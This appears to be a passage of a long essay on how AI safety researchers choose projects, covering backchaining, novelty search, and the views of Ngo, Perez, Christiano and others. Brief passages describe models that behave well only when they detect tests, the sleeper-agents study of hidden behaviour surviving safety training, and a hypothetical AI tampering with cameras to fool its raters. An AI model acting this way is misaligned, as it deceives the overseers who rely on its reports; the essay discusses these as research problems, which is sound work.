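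*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* objects that Greenblatt's framework treats political will as fixed, when people can change it. This is also a good objection to the formula, because a project can make a better world more likely as well as reduce risk within a world. With Greenblatt's revised figures, moving from Plan D to Plan A cuts the risk by 26 percentage points, so work that shifts one percentage point of probability from D to A reduces overall risk by 0.26 points. With his first figures, the reduction would be 0.38 points.

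The essay's writer runs CeSIA, a think tank that does this kind of advocacy, and asks readers to discount the argument accordingly. Readers should also allow for how hard it is to shift even one percentage point. But a demonstration of dangerous behaviour can persuade governments to act without making any particular AI system safer, and a researcher who leaves out such effects will undervalue it.

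### Acting as if a winnable world were the real one

Taken to its limit, the heuristic means ignoring the worlds you can't affect and planning as if you were in one of the others. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish calls this "playing to your outs", a term from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind and only tries to limit the damage will almost always lose. She does better to work out which draws could still win the game, her "outs", and plan on drawing one of them, even if that is unlikely.

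Leaving out a world in which none of the options helps never changes their order. Suppose the two projects above face a fourth world, with half of the total probability, in which catastrophe is certain whatever anyone does. A's value falls from 0.44 to 0.22 and B's from 0.42 to 0.21, so A is still ahead. But leaving that world out makes both projects look better than they are, which matters if the researcher is also considering work on a different problem.

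Eliezer Yudkowsky warned in April 2022 that people who reason this way seldom stop at one assumption. When they meet an unpleasant possibility, they decide that they are doomed if it is true, so they may as well assume it is false. Then they do the same with the next one. They usually don't count these assumptions, and soon they are planning for a world that is very unlikely to be the real one.

A researcher's project might help only if three assumptions hold: developers have ten more years, dangerous systems work much as present ones do, and companies accept a safeguard that makes their models far slower. She gives the first assumption a 30 percent chance, and each of the others 30 percent if the earlier ones hold. With one assumption she is planning for 30 percent of the possible futures, with two for 9 percent, and with three for 2.7 percent. The probabilities multiply as they did in the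 chain of steps in the previous section, but this is easier to forget here because she has decided to take the assumptions as given.

If her project would remove 10 points of risk when all three of her assumptions hold, its expected value is 0.27 points, which is less than A or B. If she forgets to account for those assumptions, she will credit it with the full 10 points and think it more than 20 times as good as A. To equal A, it would have to remove over 16 points when all three hold.

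Yudkowsky also argued that good luck may come, but it probably won't be the particular luck that someone's scheme needs, and people who have kept working on the situation as they see it will be best able to use it. He added that desperate schemes take resources from more realistic work and that many do harm. He published the warning on April Fools' Day, but he meant most of it. *Times that Eliezer has mentioned dying with dignity* collects remarks from late 2021 in which he already saw no way out through hard work alone and recommended preparing for an "unknown miracle" by improving humanity's position in the most likely world.

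Ladish agrees that nobody should bet on a particular clever scheme just because it would be convenient if it worked, and thinks the two of them recommend the same strategy under different names. Someone who has no outs should look for some. But Ladish distinguishes comfortable assumptions from things that have to go right for humanity to survive. A successful plan will probably need several things to go right, and it is reasonable to work on one of them even if the others look unlikely.

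A researcher can check each assumption behind her project by asking whether anybody's project would help if it were false. If every route to a good outcome requires companies to use some safety methods, she loses nothing by assuming that they will, because no project helps in the futures where they don't. If she assumes that she has ten more years, however, she ignores futures in which she has only three but could still help reduce the risk by joining someone else's faster project.

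The check depends on knowing what the routes are, and a reader of Ladish's essay doubted that people do. A card player can list the cards left in the deck, but in AI safety one of the outs may be that the situation is less bad than it looks. In that case, sensible general-purpose work would do better than a gamble on an unlikely rescue. Someone who thinks humanity has very little chance should therefore give some weight to the possibility that she is too pessimistic, especially since additional work is worth most in the worlds where the outcome is still open.

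### Work that pays off in many worlds

Some people prefer not to plan around a single possible future. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* recommends plans whose parts depend on different conditions, so that the whole plan can work even if two out of three conditions fail. If the three conditions are independent and each has a 30 percent chance of holding, a plan that needs all of them has a 2.7 percent chance of working, while a plan that needs only one has a 65.7 percent chance.

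The essay gives Google's safety plan as a partial example. Google tries to keep its models from pursuing the wrong goals and also prepares to limit the damage if one does anyway. The essay's broadest example is a research agenda by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, who ask how to reach a good outcome in each of four futures: a worldwide halt to dangerous AI development, a US national project, private development with little government intervention, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects.

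If the researcher splits her time equally between projects A and B, she removes some risk in all three worlds but has less time for each project. Assuming half the time gives half the benefit, the split is worth 0.43 points at the first set of probabilities and 0.57 at the second. It never beats the better project, and in the second case it falls 0.15 short of B. In practice she may do worse, because half a project often produces nothing that anyone can use.

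Splitting effort across several directions makes more sense for a large organisation such as Anthropic, or for the field as a whole, than for a single researcher. Because each direction has diminishing returns, moving some people from a crowded one to an empty one can increase the total impact. An individual can still broaden the field by specialising in a direction that has fewer people than it deserves, even if she thinks the future in which it would matter is a little less likely than another. She has to judge how many people it deserves, since some directions are empty for good reason.

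She could also try to find out which world she is in. If she knew before choosing, she would pick A in the easy and middling worlds and B in the hard one, and the expected reduction in risk would be 0.04 + 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.74 points, which is 0.30 more than she gets by picking A at the first set of probabilities. The same knowledge would help others facing a similar choice, so a good test of how hard alignment is could be worth much more than either project. Anthropic made gathering such evidence one of its top priorities in 2023. It is hard to find a test that would give different results in an easy world and a hard one while there is still time to change direction.

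## The argument that working backward narrows research too early

A project scores lower under all the methods described so far when nobody can say how its result would reduce the risk. A use that nobody has thought of isn't in the researcher's table of steps, so it adds nothing to the project's estimated value. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, argues that people who reason this way steer themselves away from the most important discoveries.

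He made the argument in December 2025, in a comment on Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. In that post, the company's interpretability team explained why it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. It now chose problems that would help people prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work. The team preferred problems that suited its skills and wanted its work to be useful within about ten years. It wrote that basic science without clear milestones "feels like fumbling in the dark".

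Ngo replied that important scientific contributions often come from open-ended curiosity and a drive to uncover deep truths. In a deliberately provocative version of the claim, he said that almost nobody could state a theory of change for the most important breakthroughs in advance. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how understanding mechanics and evolution would change the world. This would have been even harder before they had their theories, and harder still if they had considered only plans they expected to work within ten years. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) also answered the post, by comparing interpretability with Venetian glassmaking at a time of upheaval in the 17th century.

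Ngo argues that when a discovery supplies new concepts, forecasts of its impact will tend to be too low, rather than erring in either direction, because nobody can yet describe the uses that depend on those concepts. Someone who ranks projects by forecast impact will therefore keep rejecting this kind of work, however careful she is.

The historical examples are weaker than the argument. People remember Newton and Darwin because they succeeded, and nobody has counted the equally curious people whose work led nowhere. Newton himself put years into alchemy. Both men also had definite questions, about how the planets move and where species come from. Their careers show only that a scientist who has a goal can do without a chain of steps leading to a practical benefit.

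### How the narrowing happens

A researcher can only work backward through steps she can think of, and some necessary steps look like mistakes. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips harder when you pull your fingers apart. To get free, you first have to push them together, which seems to take you further from the goal.

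Her chain also has to use today's concepts. When she plans to test whether monitors can rely on a model's written reasoning, for instance, she assumes that reasoning, monitors and misbehaviour are the right concepts. If there is a better way to describe these systems that nobody has found yet, she can't include it in her plan, however carefully she works backward. Ngo sees the same problem in politics. He thinks people who argue for or against a pause in AI development have settled on one familiar policy too early, when a rapidly changing world may allow policies that nobody could have conceived of before.

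Working backward can also make people's projects too alike. Suppose ten teams each have a 10 percent chance of solving a problem. If they succeed or fail independently, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one succeeds. If they have all copied the same chain of reasoning, and all succeed if its central assumption is true and fail otherwise, that chance is only 10 percent. The expected number of successes is one in both cases, but if one solution is enough, the independent teams are much more likely to provide it.

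Shared tests can have a similar effect. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh complains that methods for looking inside models have to compete with methods that need fewer resources and don't look inside at all. Work on looking inside models then survives only if it beats them, whether or not it helped anyone understand a model.

Finally, a sense of urgency can stop people from having ideas. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's essay *Please don't throw your mind away* opens with a dialogue about this, in which a newcomer to the field is studying machine learning because the situation seems to demand it. When Benson-Tilsen asks what has struck them as fun lately, they mention a video of an octopus making a strange swirling movement, and they already have a theory that it is a signal to a mate or a predator. They love animal behaviour but haven't thought about it recently because they have been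 trying to learn machine learning.

Benson-Tilsen separates playful thinking from urgent thinking. Urgent thinking starts from how someone wants the world to go, and it includes both backward and forward chaining. Playful thinking needs no such justification, so a researcher who never works backward can still lose it. Benson-Tilsen gives several reasons to protect playful thinking. People know more about what is worth thinking about than they can put into words, and they ignore that knowledge when they demand a stated reason for every thought. Play also gives them practice in finding problems, which they seldom get from assigned textbooks. And because people enjoy different things, play makes their ideas less alike.

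One reader of the essay described considering each new idea for a few seconds, then asking whether it was really impactful. The answer was almost always "probably not", so the reader never explored related ideas, although even very useful ideas look unpromising at first. Another reader found that the few ideas that passed this kind of filter had been cut down and distorted to fit the goal.

This evidence is all testimony. Some readers said they had their best ideas when they felt little guilt or obligation, but people may also feel less guilty when their work is going well. One reader found it suspiciously convenient that the essay's examples of fun were mostly mathematics and physics, when most people prefer sport, drawing or dancing. Benson-Tilsen answered that the essay is about playful thinking, which is narrower than fun. The essay criticizes people who stop thinking about something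 that fascinates them because they can't see how it helps with alignment, but it doesn't oppose fast, intense work.

These problems have different remedies. A funder can reduce copying by supporting people who disagree about the risk, and each of them can still work backward. A researcher can relieve the pressure by leaving part of her week without a set purpose. Neither remedy is enough when nobody would recognise a necessary step as necessary, because somebody then has to find it while looking for something else.

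### A search that ignores its goal

Lehman and Stanley built a formal version of such a search. They worked with evolutionary algorithms, which test a population of candidate solutions, let the highest scorers reproduce with small random changes, and repeat. Their candidates were small neural networks that steered a simulated robot through a maze. An ordinary algorithm gives a network a higher score the closer its robot finishes to the exit. Lehman and Stanley's *novelty search* gives it a higher score the further its robot finishes from the places where other robots have finished:

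*novelty of a robot = average distance from its finishing point to the k nearest finishing points of other robots.*

The other robots are those in the current population and an archive. The algorithm adds a robot to the archive whenever its novelty exceeds a set threshold, which makes the search less likely to return to places it has already reached. The exit does not affect the score. But once robots have finished in all the places that are easy to reach, a network can score well only by getting its robot round more walls, and eventually a robot reaches the exit.

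The mazes had dead ends that ran close to the exit. A search that rewards closeness gets stuck in them, because every way out first leads away from the exit. Lehman and Stanley call such a problem *deceptive*. As a check, they also ran a version that chose at random which networks reproduced. The table shows how many runs found the exit.

| Maze | Rewarding closeness to the exit | Rewarding novelty | Random selection |
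|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not tried |

In the medium maze, novelty search was also about three times faster, taking 18,274 robot tests on average, against 56,334 for the search that rewarded closeness. In the hard maze, rewarding closeness was no better than choosing at random. Novelty search also did better when Lehman and Stanley evolved a two-legged robot to walk. Its walkers covered 4.0 metres on average, against 2.9 metres for a search that rewarded distance.

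Novelty search depends on which differences count as new. In one version, Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its final distance from the exit, and rewarded it for finishing at a distance no other robot had. This version solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. It treated robots in opposite corners as identical if they were equally far from the exit, so it often missed the one on the right path. Researchers who record only benchmark scores could likewise treat two very different findings as identical because they score the same.

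### Where novelty search fails

The last row of the table shows the main weakness of novelty search. With two outer walls removed, a robot can wander into the empty space around the maze and keep finishing in new places without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search then showed no statistically significant advantage over the ordinary search, and both nearly always failed. Lehman and Stanley expect similar trouble in tasks such as classifying patterns, where nothing like a wall limits what a candidate can do. They also note that novelty search does not reward refining a solution after finding one, and suggest using an ordinary search to refine its best results. They warn against concluding that searching for novelty is "better".

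Novelty search also succeeds less often in more deceptive mazes. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports that novelty search solved a very hard maze in 85 of 100 runs and an even more deceptive one in 48, while a search that rewarded closeness to the goal never solved either. A method that rewards unexpected behaviour did better than both, solving the two mazes in 99 and 67 runs.

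A later result suggests that part of the problem is using a single score. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) keeps the goal but divides the reward among regions of the maze, so four regions give four scores. The method worked better with more scores, and with 16 or 64 it beat MAP-Elites, a well-known algorithm that preserves variety by keeping the best candidate of each kind. Separate scores probably also protect unusual candidates, since a robot that does well in a neglected region can survive even if its total is poor.

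### What carries over to human research

*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, by the inventors of novelty search, extends the idea to human discovery. It argues that the more ambitious a goal is, the less anyone learns from measuring progress toward it. As indirect support, it points out that technology, mathematics and art have no single fixed goal. This support is quite weak, because a civilisation can lack a common goal while nearly every inventor in it has one.

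The robots that failed in the hard maze weren't working backward, because they had a score but no plan. Someone with a map could trace the route from the exit back to the entrance with little trouble from dead ends. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against judging research by steady improvement on a measure than against backchaining. They do apply to backchaining when the researcher has no map and has filled the gaps in her chain with whatever looks closest to the goal, which probably happens often in alignment.

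Research also lacks some of the conditions that novelty search needs. The algorithm needed about 35,000 tests on average to solve the hard maze, whereas a researcher might finish a few dozen projects in a career. It also checked whether each robot had reached the exit, so it could stop once one had. If somebody found a solution to alignment by accident, other people might not recognise it.

It is also unclear whether research has anything like the maze's walls to confine a search for novelty. A researcher can go on finding new facts about language models indefinitely, and most of them will be no more useful than new positions outside the maze. Her taste may limit the search by ruling out findings that are new but dull. Lehman and Stanley propose a similar limit for their algorithm, rewarding novelty only in candidates that meet some minimum standard. For an alignment researcher, the standard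 could be that a project concerns a behaviour of a capable model that nobody can explain. That is much easier to check than a complete theory of impact, and it still keeps her search within useful bounds.

### Whether small improvements are enough

Ngo's comment also argued more broadly that a generation of AI safety researchers had become "marginalist", meaning that they thought only about small improvements, and that whole parts of the field weren't even trying to do work that could solve misalignment. After quoting Buck Shlegeris, who spends much of his time on cheap measures that a company with a low safety budget might adopt, Ngo commented that everyone seemed to have given up. He thought earlier researchers at least knew what it would feel like to make progress in understanding intelligence.

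He later regretted the word, because it covered both people who mainly produce evidence to persuade politicians and people who do engineering work on the models. He wants more science, meaning work that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and whose success people could confirm before they had to rely on it. He fears that pragmatic interpretability will drift away from this. For example, a project could start by trying to stop models from behaving differently during tests and end up gathering evidence for company leaders instead.

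Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from the kind of work Ngo was criticising, and that anyone who thinks such work can succeed should generally lean toward it. Shah listed several methods that could prevent a catastrophe even if people might not know in advance that they would work, including monitoring models' written reasoning and controlling models that might be misaligned.

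Shah's point about progress is probably true, but it doesn't rebut the claim about breakthroughs, because small steps can make up most of a field's progress and still depend on a few unplanned discoveries. As Shah acknowledged, "engineering" in this exchange also includes much academic work that most people would call science. Shah's stronger argument is that large reductions in risk don't require a breakthrough. If 40 known measures would deal with much of the problem, as Shlegeris believes, researchers who work through them have not given up.

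Ngo questions whether the ordinary work helps at all. He considers only interpretability and agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed systems, to be robustly good. He can't tell whether training models on human ratings, testing them for dangerous abilities, or almost any work on AI governance does more good than harm. He puts the chance of catastrophe below 50 percent, and he doesn't think that everyone will die unless somebody understands intelligence from first principles.

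Shah agrees that any part of the field has at least a 10 percent chance of making things worse, but expects the total effect to be substantially positive. If the good and bad outcomes are equally large, a 90 percent chance of good and a 10 percent chance of harm give an expected benefit of 80 percent of the good outcome, while equal chances give an expected benefit of zero. Shah and Ngo disagree mainly about these chances. Shah also wondered whether Ngo prefers to avoid actions that might backfire, even when their expected effect is good. If so, better evidence about the chances would settle only part of the disagreement.

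### Whether curiosity is safe

Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, accepted that curiosity often drives important science, but asked whether it had also led to humanity's present trouble, since curious people did much of the work that made AI powerful. Dai would hesitate to tell even safety researchers to follow their curiosity. Some dangers are hard for companies and governments to see, and a researcher who solves only the visible ones may make a developer more willing to release a system that is still dangerous.

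Interpretability provides some evidence for this worry. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends the field by listing discoveries that led to better AI. Researchers used a method for explaining image classifiers to build a record-setting one in 2013, and the discovery of "induction heads", a mechanism inside language models, led to better designs for another type of model. Such benefits are hard to predict, which supports Ngo's argument. But they made AI more capable, and someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast may consider them harms.

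Ngo answered that the first AI researchers did try to understand cognition, and that deep learning took over when the field put that aside to improve scores easier to measure. On this account, AI became dangerous because people stopped being curious about the right thing. He admitted that such a story is easy to fit to the facts afterwards. The story also gives little help to someone choosing a project, because she can't know whether others will use her findings to understand models or to build stronger ones.

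They also disagreed about whether people can do better by reasoning about consequences. Dai doubts that curiosity or good character will lead people to the right strategy on the first try in a fast-changing world. But when Ngo asked for cases where reasoning about consequences had gone well, Dai had trouble finding good examples and explained that people are very bad at it. Ngo took this as a reason to prefer methods that rely on it less. His conclusion is reasonable for predictions that depend on many uncertain steps. But a researcher can often spot an obvious route to harm, such as a finding that would make training much cheaper, even if she can't predict the benefits. She can follow her curiosity and still check for obvious harms before she publishes.

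### How many people should explore

The DeepMind team expected the objection that it was giving up breakthroughs for quick results. It granted that a few undirected basic science projects might be worth far more than any directed one, and that some fraction of the field should pursue such work. Its members disagree about how large that fraction should be. But they expect that the field already has too much curiosity-driven work, because many researchers find it the most appealing, and they conclude that the next researcher choosing what to work on should move toward pragmatism.

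If the tails are heavy, people will find it hard to learn from experience who is right. Suppose a directed project reliably gives 1 unit of benefit, and an exploratory project gives 150 units if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Exploratory projects are the better choice if 1 percent of them succeed, since they then average 1.5 units each, but the worse choice if only 0.4 percent succeed, since they then average 0.6. The chance that 100 exploratory projects all fail is 37 percent in the first case and 67 percent in the second, so 100 failures in a row would be only weak evidence that people should stop exploring.

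The claim that there is already too much exploration depends on which researchers one counts. The team was writing for interpretability researchers, who may well prefer elegant problems. Ngo was writing about AI safety as a whole, where more than 500 people work on adjusting the behaviour of existing models, according to the estimate in Arb Research's survey. Interpretability could have too many explorers while the whole field has too few. If so, funders and heads of large teams can move some interpretability researchers toward planned work and some people in other areas toward exploration, without deciding whether curiosity is better than planning.

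The DeepMind team also gives particular weight to the possibility that AGI arrives within two to five years. If it does, a discovery that takes decades to become useful, as Newton's and Darwin's ideas did, would come too late to help. Someone who expects AGI to take several decades has much more reason to accept Ngo's advice, even if they agree with the team about everything else.

An individual researcher has to consider what she would add to the field, including whether she is good at noticing things other people miss and whether she can work for months without a clear result. The lack of a theory of impact should worry her less for a project that might change how people understand AI systems than for one more measurement by a familiar method. People can usually foresee the uses of another measurement, so if nobody can think of any, there probably aren't any.

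## How experienced researchers say they choose projects

In *How I select alignment research projects*, a 2024 interview, Anthropic researcher Ethan Perez describes two ways he starts projects. Working top-down, he picks a problem he wants to solve and then looks for an approach that would make progress on it. Working bottom-up, he notices that a technique seems to work, or that a model has done something interesting, and pursues it with only a rough idea of how it relates to reducing risk. These are close to backchaining and forward-chaining, although his top-down projects start from a recognised safety problem rather than from an averted catastrophe.

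Perez's tests of *situational awareness* began bottom-up. A model has situational awareness if it can identify facts about its own circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it. A model that detects tests might behave well only during them. Perez knew that other people cared about this, but he hadn't ranked it against other problems or spent half a day reading about it. He woke up with an idea for a question that might get an interesting response, tried it on some models, and saw how he could study the subject further.

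In this mode Perez writes up a day's worth of experiments, adds why he thinks they matter, and sends the document to other researchers. Their comments help him decide whether to go on. He therefore tends to work out his theory of impact during the project. He thinks he loses little this way, because an idea that turns out not to matter may have taken him only a couple of hours. He also finds it hard to discuss whether a direction is important without a specific experiment to refer to.

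This approach depends on quick experiments. Perez is wary of a project if one round of experiments takes more than a day, since he can't run it overnight and see the results in the morning. He is also wary if it needs a month of preparation before the first result. He accepts that some ideas are good enough to justify the extra time, and suggests reinforcement learning from human feedback as a possible example.

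Two of his projects changed direction when one step proved harder than he thought it should be. In one, he was paying workers at Surge, a data company, to write questions that would show whether models say they want power, and each round took about a week. One Friday he told his collaborators that he would get language models to write the questions instead, and by the end of the weekend he had a set of working tests. The work had taken up a fifth of his time, and it then became his main project.

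Earlier, as an intern at DeepMind, Perez was looking for hard questions whose answers people did not know. He searched through real Google queries, but most were too factual, and then a colleague suggested generating the questions with a language model. The project eventually became a paper on using language models to find flaws in other language models. Perez had a purpose before he started in both cases, so they are weak evidence that researchers can do without one. But he found better methods by working on the problem, and he might not have thought of them while planning.

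### When Perez works backward

Perez says quick, opportunistic work suits a subject few people have explored. When GPT-3 appeared in 2020, hardly any alignment researchers were studying language models, and he could learn a lot in a day or two. He still advises his collaborators to experiment whenever a new model is clearly more capable than the last or can do something new, such as running code.

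By 2024 Perez had two reasons to work top-down more often. Other people had already done many of the easy projects, and some safety problems now had deadlines because Anthropic and other companies had adopted policies that required certain safeguards before they built more capable models. Perez expected people to do serious harm soon by getting models to ignore their safety training, so he chose to work on making models resist such attacks. His team could train the model itself to resist, add a separate monitor, or look for signs of an attack inside the model, and he wanted to find out by experiment which worked best.

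In the "sleeper agents" project, researchers deliberately gave models hidden bad behaviour and found that standard safety training sometimes failed to remove it. Perez says they arrived at this design partly because his colleague Evan Hubinger spent a week thinking about which kind of failure to demonstrate. They were unsure what would be scientifically interesting or would matter to policymakers, and they could not have found out by running an experiment.

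The two examples suggest a reasonable rule for dividing time between thinking and experimenting. Trying an idea is often the fastest way to find out whether it will work, but more experiments don't help much when a researcher doesn't know whether it would matter if it did. To check whether a project would matter, Perez sends people a two-page plan before he commits to it. He says the most useful comment at that stage is often that the project wouldn't be very important even if it were extremely successful. He also warns that a purely bottom-up approach suits junior researchers less well unless a mentor helps them choose a direction.

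### Whether the field lacks ideas or execution

A reader of the interview thought nobody should copy the way Perez chooses projects, which the reader described as forward-chaining from whatever seems quick and easy while paying attention to what other people talk about. The reader argued that such projects would reliably produce publications but have "basically-zero counterfactual impact", because somebody else would probably have done something similar. Claude Shannon's information theory is an example of work with high counterfactual impact. Communications engineers of the early 20th century would have said that different kinds of signal need different hardware, and apparently nobody else was close to Shannon's discovery that one channel can carry them all about equally well.

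Perez tries to avoid duplicating work. He recommends a half-hour talk with any group that has a similar project. If both groups are working on the same problem, he thinks they should join forces or one of them should move on. This keeps him from repeating what others are doing now, but the critic also worried about projects that others would have done a little later anyway. The critic predicted that Perez's way of choosing projects would lead to low impact, but didn't name a project of his that made no difference.

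Perez replied that people who don't like his research should ignore his advice on choosing projects. He thinks some existing agendas are fairly promising but have too few people working on them, so a fast team could double the good work done on one of them. Someone who thinks the existing agendas are unpromising, or already get more work than they deserve, should choose differently. He guessed that he and the critic disagreed about whether alignment is short of ideas or short of people to carry them out.

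Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agenda would lower the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point if its central idea is sound and somebody finishes the work in time. A second team would raise the chance of finishing in time from 20 to 40 percent. That team would lower the expected risk by 0.06 points if the idea has a 30 percent chance of being sound, but by only 0.002 points if the chance is 1 percent, in which case the team should probably look for a better idea.

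Perez recommends thinking about this choice with a framework from the machine learning researcher Tim Dettmers (2017), which divides the credit for an idea's impact equally among having the idea, communicating it and making it work. Dettmers argues that someone who had every idea in deep learning but couldn't explain or use any of them would deserve no credit, because the ideas would have no effect. People who do the same kind of work share its third of the credit. If one person has the ideas, 1,000 people communicate them and 1,000 implement them, the first person gets a third and everyone else gets 1/3,000. By this reasoning, a researcher who wants the most impact should do the kind of work that the fewest people do.

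An average share of credit usually differs from what one more person would add, but the two agree under one simple assumption. If a field's output is proportional to the cube root of

*people with ideas × people who communicate them × people who implement them*,

then adding one person to a large group of *n* people raises output by a fraction of about 1/(3*n*), which is exactly that person's share in Dettmers's scheme. The formula treats the people in each group as equally good. Perez's critic thinks the trouble is the quality of the ideas, and counting people doesn't measure that.

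Perez's question about ideas and execution also leaves out communication. In another of Dettmers's examples, one person has all the ideas but can explain them only to a second person. The second can explain them only to a third, who can explain them to everyone. Using PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, Dettmers gives 43 percent of the credit to the second person, 34 percent to the first and 23 percent to the third. The shares depend on the algorithm, but none of the ideas would have spread without the second person.

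In practice it can be hard to separate an idea from its execution. *Idea Economics* describes one of its writer's own ideas, which the Center for AI Safety took up, and credits the center with shaping the vision as well as doing most of the work.

If Buck Shlegeris is right that about 40 known measures would deal with much of the problem, alignment is short of people to carry them out, and Perez's approach suits it well. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, is much less hopeful about such work. He warns in *So You Want To Make Marginal Progress* (February 2025) that a solution to a small part of a problem is probably worthless unless it would fit many possible solutions to the rest. One participant in the discussion that followed thought it "extremely obvious" that a change of paradigm will make much of today's work obsolete before superintelligence arrives, while another did not. A third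 pointed out that the field may still need many people to work on small problems, because solving one of them might unexpectedly solve the main one.

### Looking for a story in which a method fails

Paul Christiano, whom TIME calls one of the principal architects of reinforcement learning from human feedback, worked at OpenAI for four years and left in 2021 to set up the Alignment Research Center. In an account from that year, he says that he alternates between thinking of a training method that might keep an AI system from deceiving people or resisting correction, and thinking of a plausible story in which the method fails. One such story is enough for him to reject the method, even if he doesn't know how likely it is. He also rejects methods that would leave a system unable to compete with less safe ones.

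His first example resembles the technique he helped develop. An AI system predicts what its cameras would show if it carried out various plans, people rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the highest-rated plan. In the story of failure, the system understands the world better than the raters and finds a plan that tampers with the cameras so that everything looks wonderful.

Christiano then gives the raters AI assistants to point out consequences they have missed. This fails if the system has information the assistants can't extract, such as what software is running on a computer the cameras don't show. Next he considers requiring the system to describe the world in terms people can understand. In his first story of how this could fail, the system simulates the world atom by atom. He notices that this is impossible, because a computer can't simulate a world that includes itself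 in such detail. He finds that the difficulty remains in a more realistic version of the story, so he goes back to looking for a better method.

Like Perez, Christiano wants fast feedback, but he gets it by trying to think of a way a method could fail. He says this is often easier than finding out how the method behaves in practice. He also doesn't have to know what future AI will look like, because he is looking for a method that works in every plausible case.

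He guessed that he had a 25 to 50 percent chance of finding a method for which nobody could think of a plausible failure. If he didn't, he expected to find simple cases that showed why alignment is so hard. He also thought there was perhaps a 50 percent chance that theory would produce no big insights and only experiments would matter, so he wanted other people to run experiments at the same time.

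It is hard to decide which stories are plausible. One reader thought the general worry that developers can't fully control what a system learns could count against any method. Christiano replied that he wanted a description of how something bad happens. That requirement rules out the vaguest objections, but nobody can fill in every detail of a story, so two careful people may still disagree about whether a method has failed. Another reader wasn't convinced that adding AI assistants was the right next step, because the assistants would have to be aligned too.

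### Problems that are hard to explain to anyone else

In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen recommends a similar exercise to people who want to work on what Benson-Tilsen considers the core of the problem. The advice assumes that alignment is probably harder than anything people have ever done and that nobody is close to knowing how to solve it. Benson-Tilsen suggests that beginners take five complete designs for a safe and useful AGI and work out why each would fail, then invent one or two designs and break those too. A complete design is better practice than a component, because a researcher who works on one component can assume without noticing that some other part will solve the hard problem.

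After each failure, she should look for a general lesson. She might guess that no design can work unless it has a certain feature, then try to think of a design that works without it. Her guess will often be wrong, but it gives her something definite to test.

Benson-Tilsen's advice conflicts with Perez's reliance on other people's reactions. Benson-Tilsen thinks the most important problems are hard to explain, so they attract less funding and fewer mentors and collaborators. He advises researchers to notice when they hope an idea is good because it might bring them recognition, and to learn from others without accepting their basic assumptions. If he is right, a two-page plan that gets enthusiastic comments may be about the wrong problem. But a bad idea can also be hard to explain, and researchers who discount other people's doubts may take longer to find out that their idea is bad.

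Discussing the advice, Benson-Tilsen compares solving alignment to reaching the moon with the technology of ancient Greece. In this comparison, most of today's leading alignment research is like making nicer sketches of the moon, most agent foundations research is like mathematics that leads to calculus after a very long time, and nobody knows what kind of work would reach the moon within 100 years. Benson-Tilsen still values research that makes the danger clearer to other people, and thinks it may matter more at present than alignment research because it could help slow AI development. The advice draws on about ten years of work on alignment, but Benson-Tilsen doesn't claim to have solved the problem or to know whether the people they mentored did better as a result.

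Thane Ruthenis, who works on a theory of how AI systems represent the world, thinks that alignment research can be too concrete or too abstract. A researcher who catalogues how one language model responds to thousands of prompts may learn little that applies to AGI, and one who starts by asking why anything exists might reach alignment far too late. Ruthenis advises choosing the most concrete project that would still be enough to solve the problem. Personal fit is a risky guide, because people can be good at work that is irrelevant to the problem.

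Ruthenis admits that people who disagree about how closely AGI will resemble present language models will apply this rule differently. The rule also requires a single project to be enough on its own, so it will reject a useful partial safeguard. One reader favours neglected directions but would still consider the researcher's own preferences, because they can greatly affect how productive she is.

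Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, similarly argues that machine learning researchers in general put too much effort into two extremes, raising benchmark scores and developing idealised theory that often doesn't apply to modern systems. The paper recommends asking what pattern researchers should see in the behaviour of modern models if an idea is right, and designing an experiment to detect that pattern. For example, a researcher who thinks that rewarding short answers makes a model's reasoning vague can predict that the reasoning will stay clear if she removes the reward. She could test this quickly, as Perez would want, and learn something about the cause whatever the result.

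Wentworth deals with uncertainty by making several plans and looking for obstacles that appear in many of them. *The Plan − 2023 Version* applies this to someone trying to invent a solid-state amplifier, such as the transistor. That person could look for patterns in experimental results and for models that explain many of them at once, which would help in many possible futures. *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets* describes a plan as a forecast of how things might go, and the researcher tries to remove the obstacles that the plans share. This kind of backchaining can survive the failure of any one plan. It still depends on how varied the plans are, since one person's plans may share an obstacle only because they share an assumption. One sceptic doubted that anyone can predict where the obstacles will be in such an uncertain field.

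### Eleven questions to ask about a project

In January 2023, Orpheus16 and danesherbs published Dane Sherburn's eleven questions for ranking projects. The questions cover a project's theory of impact as well as much more practical concerns, and the table groups them by topic.

| Subject | Sherburn's questions |
|---|---|
| Impact | Is there a believable story in which the project reduces the risk? Could it increase the risk, for example by making AI more capable? |
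| What he would learn | Can he explain the research question in a few sentences? Could any likely result change his mind? |
| Feasibility | Could a mentor give useful guidance? Will he get feedback within a day or a week? Can he run experiments efficiently, perhaps without training a model? Can he get the data, models, computing power and money? Does the project excite him? Does it fit the time he has? Could he leave it easily? |

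Seven of the eleven questions are about feasibility, but the list doesn't include weights. Ranking projects by their number of good answers would be a mistake, because a project with no believable route to impact could still do well on the other ten questions. It makes more sense to rule out projects that fail on impact, then use the other questions to choose among the rest.

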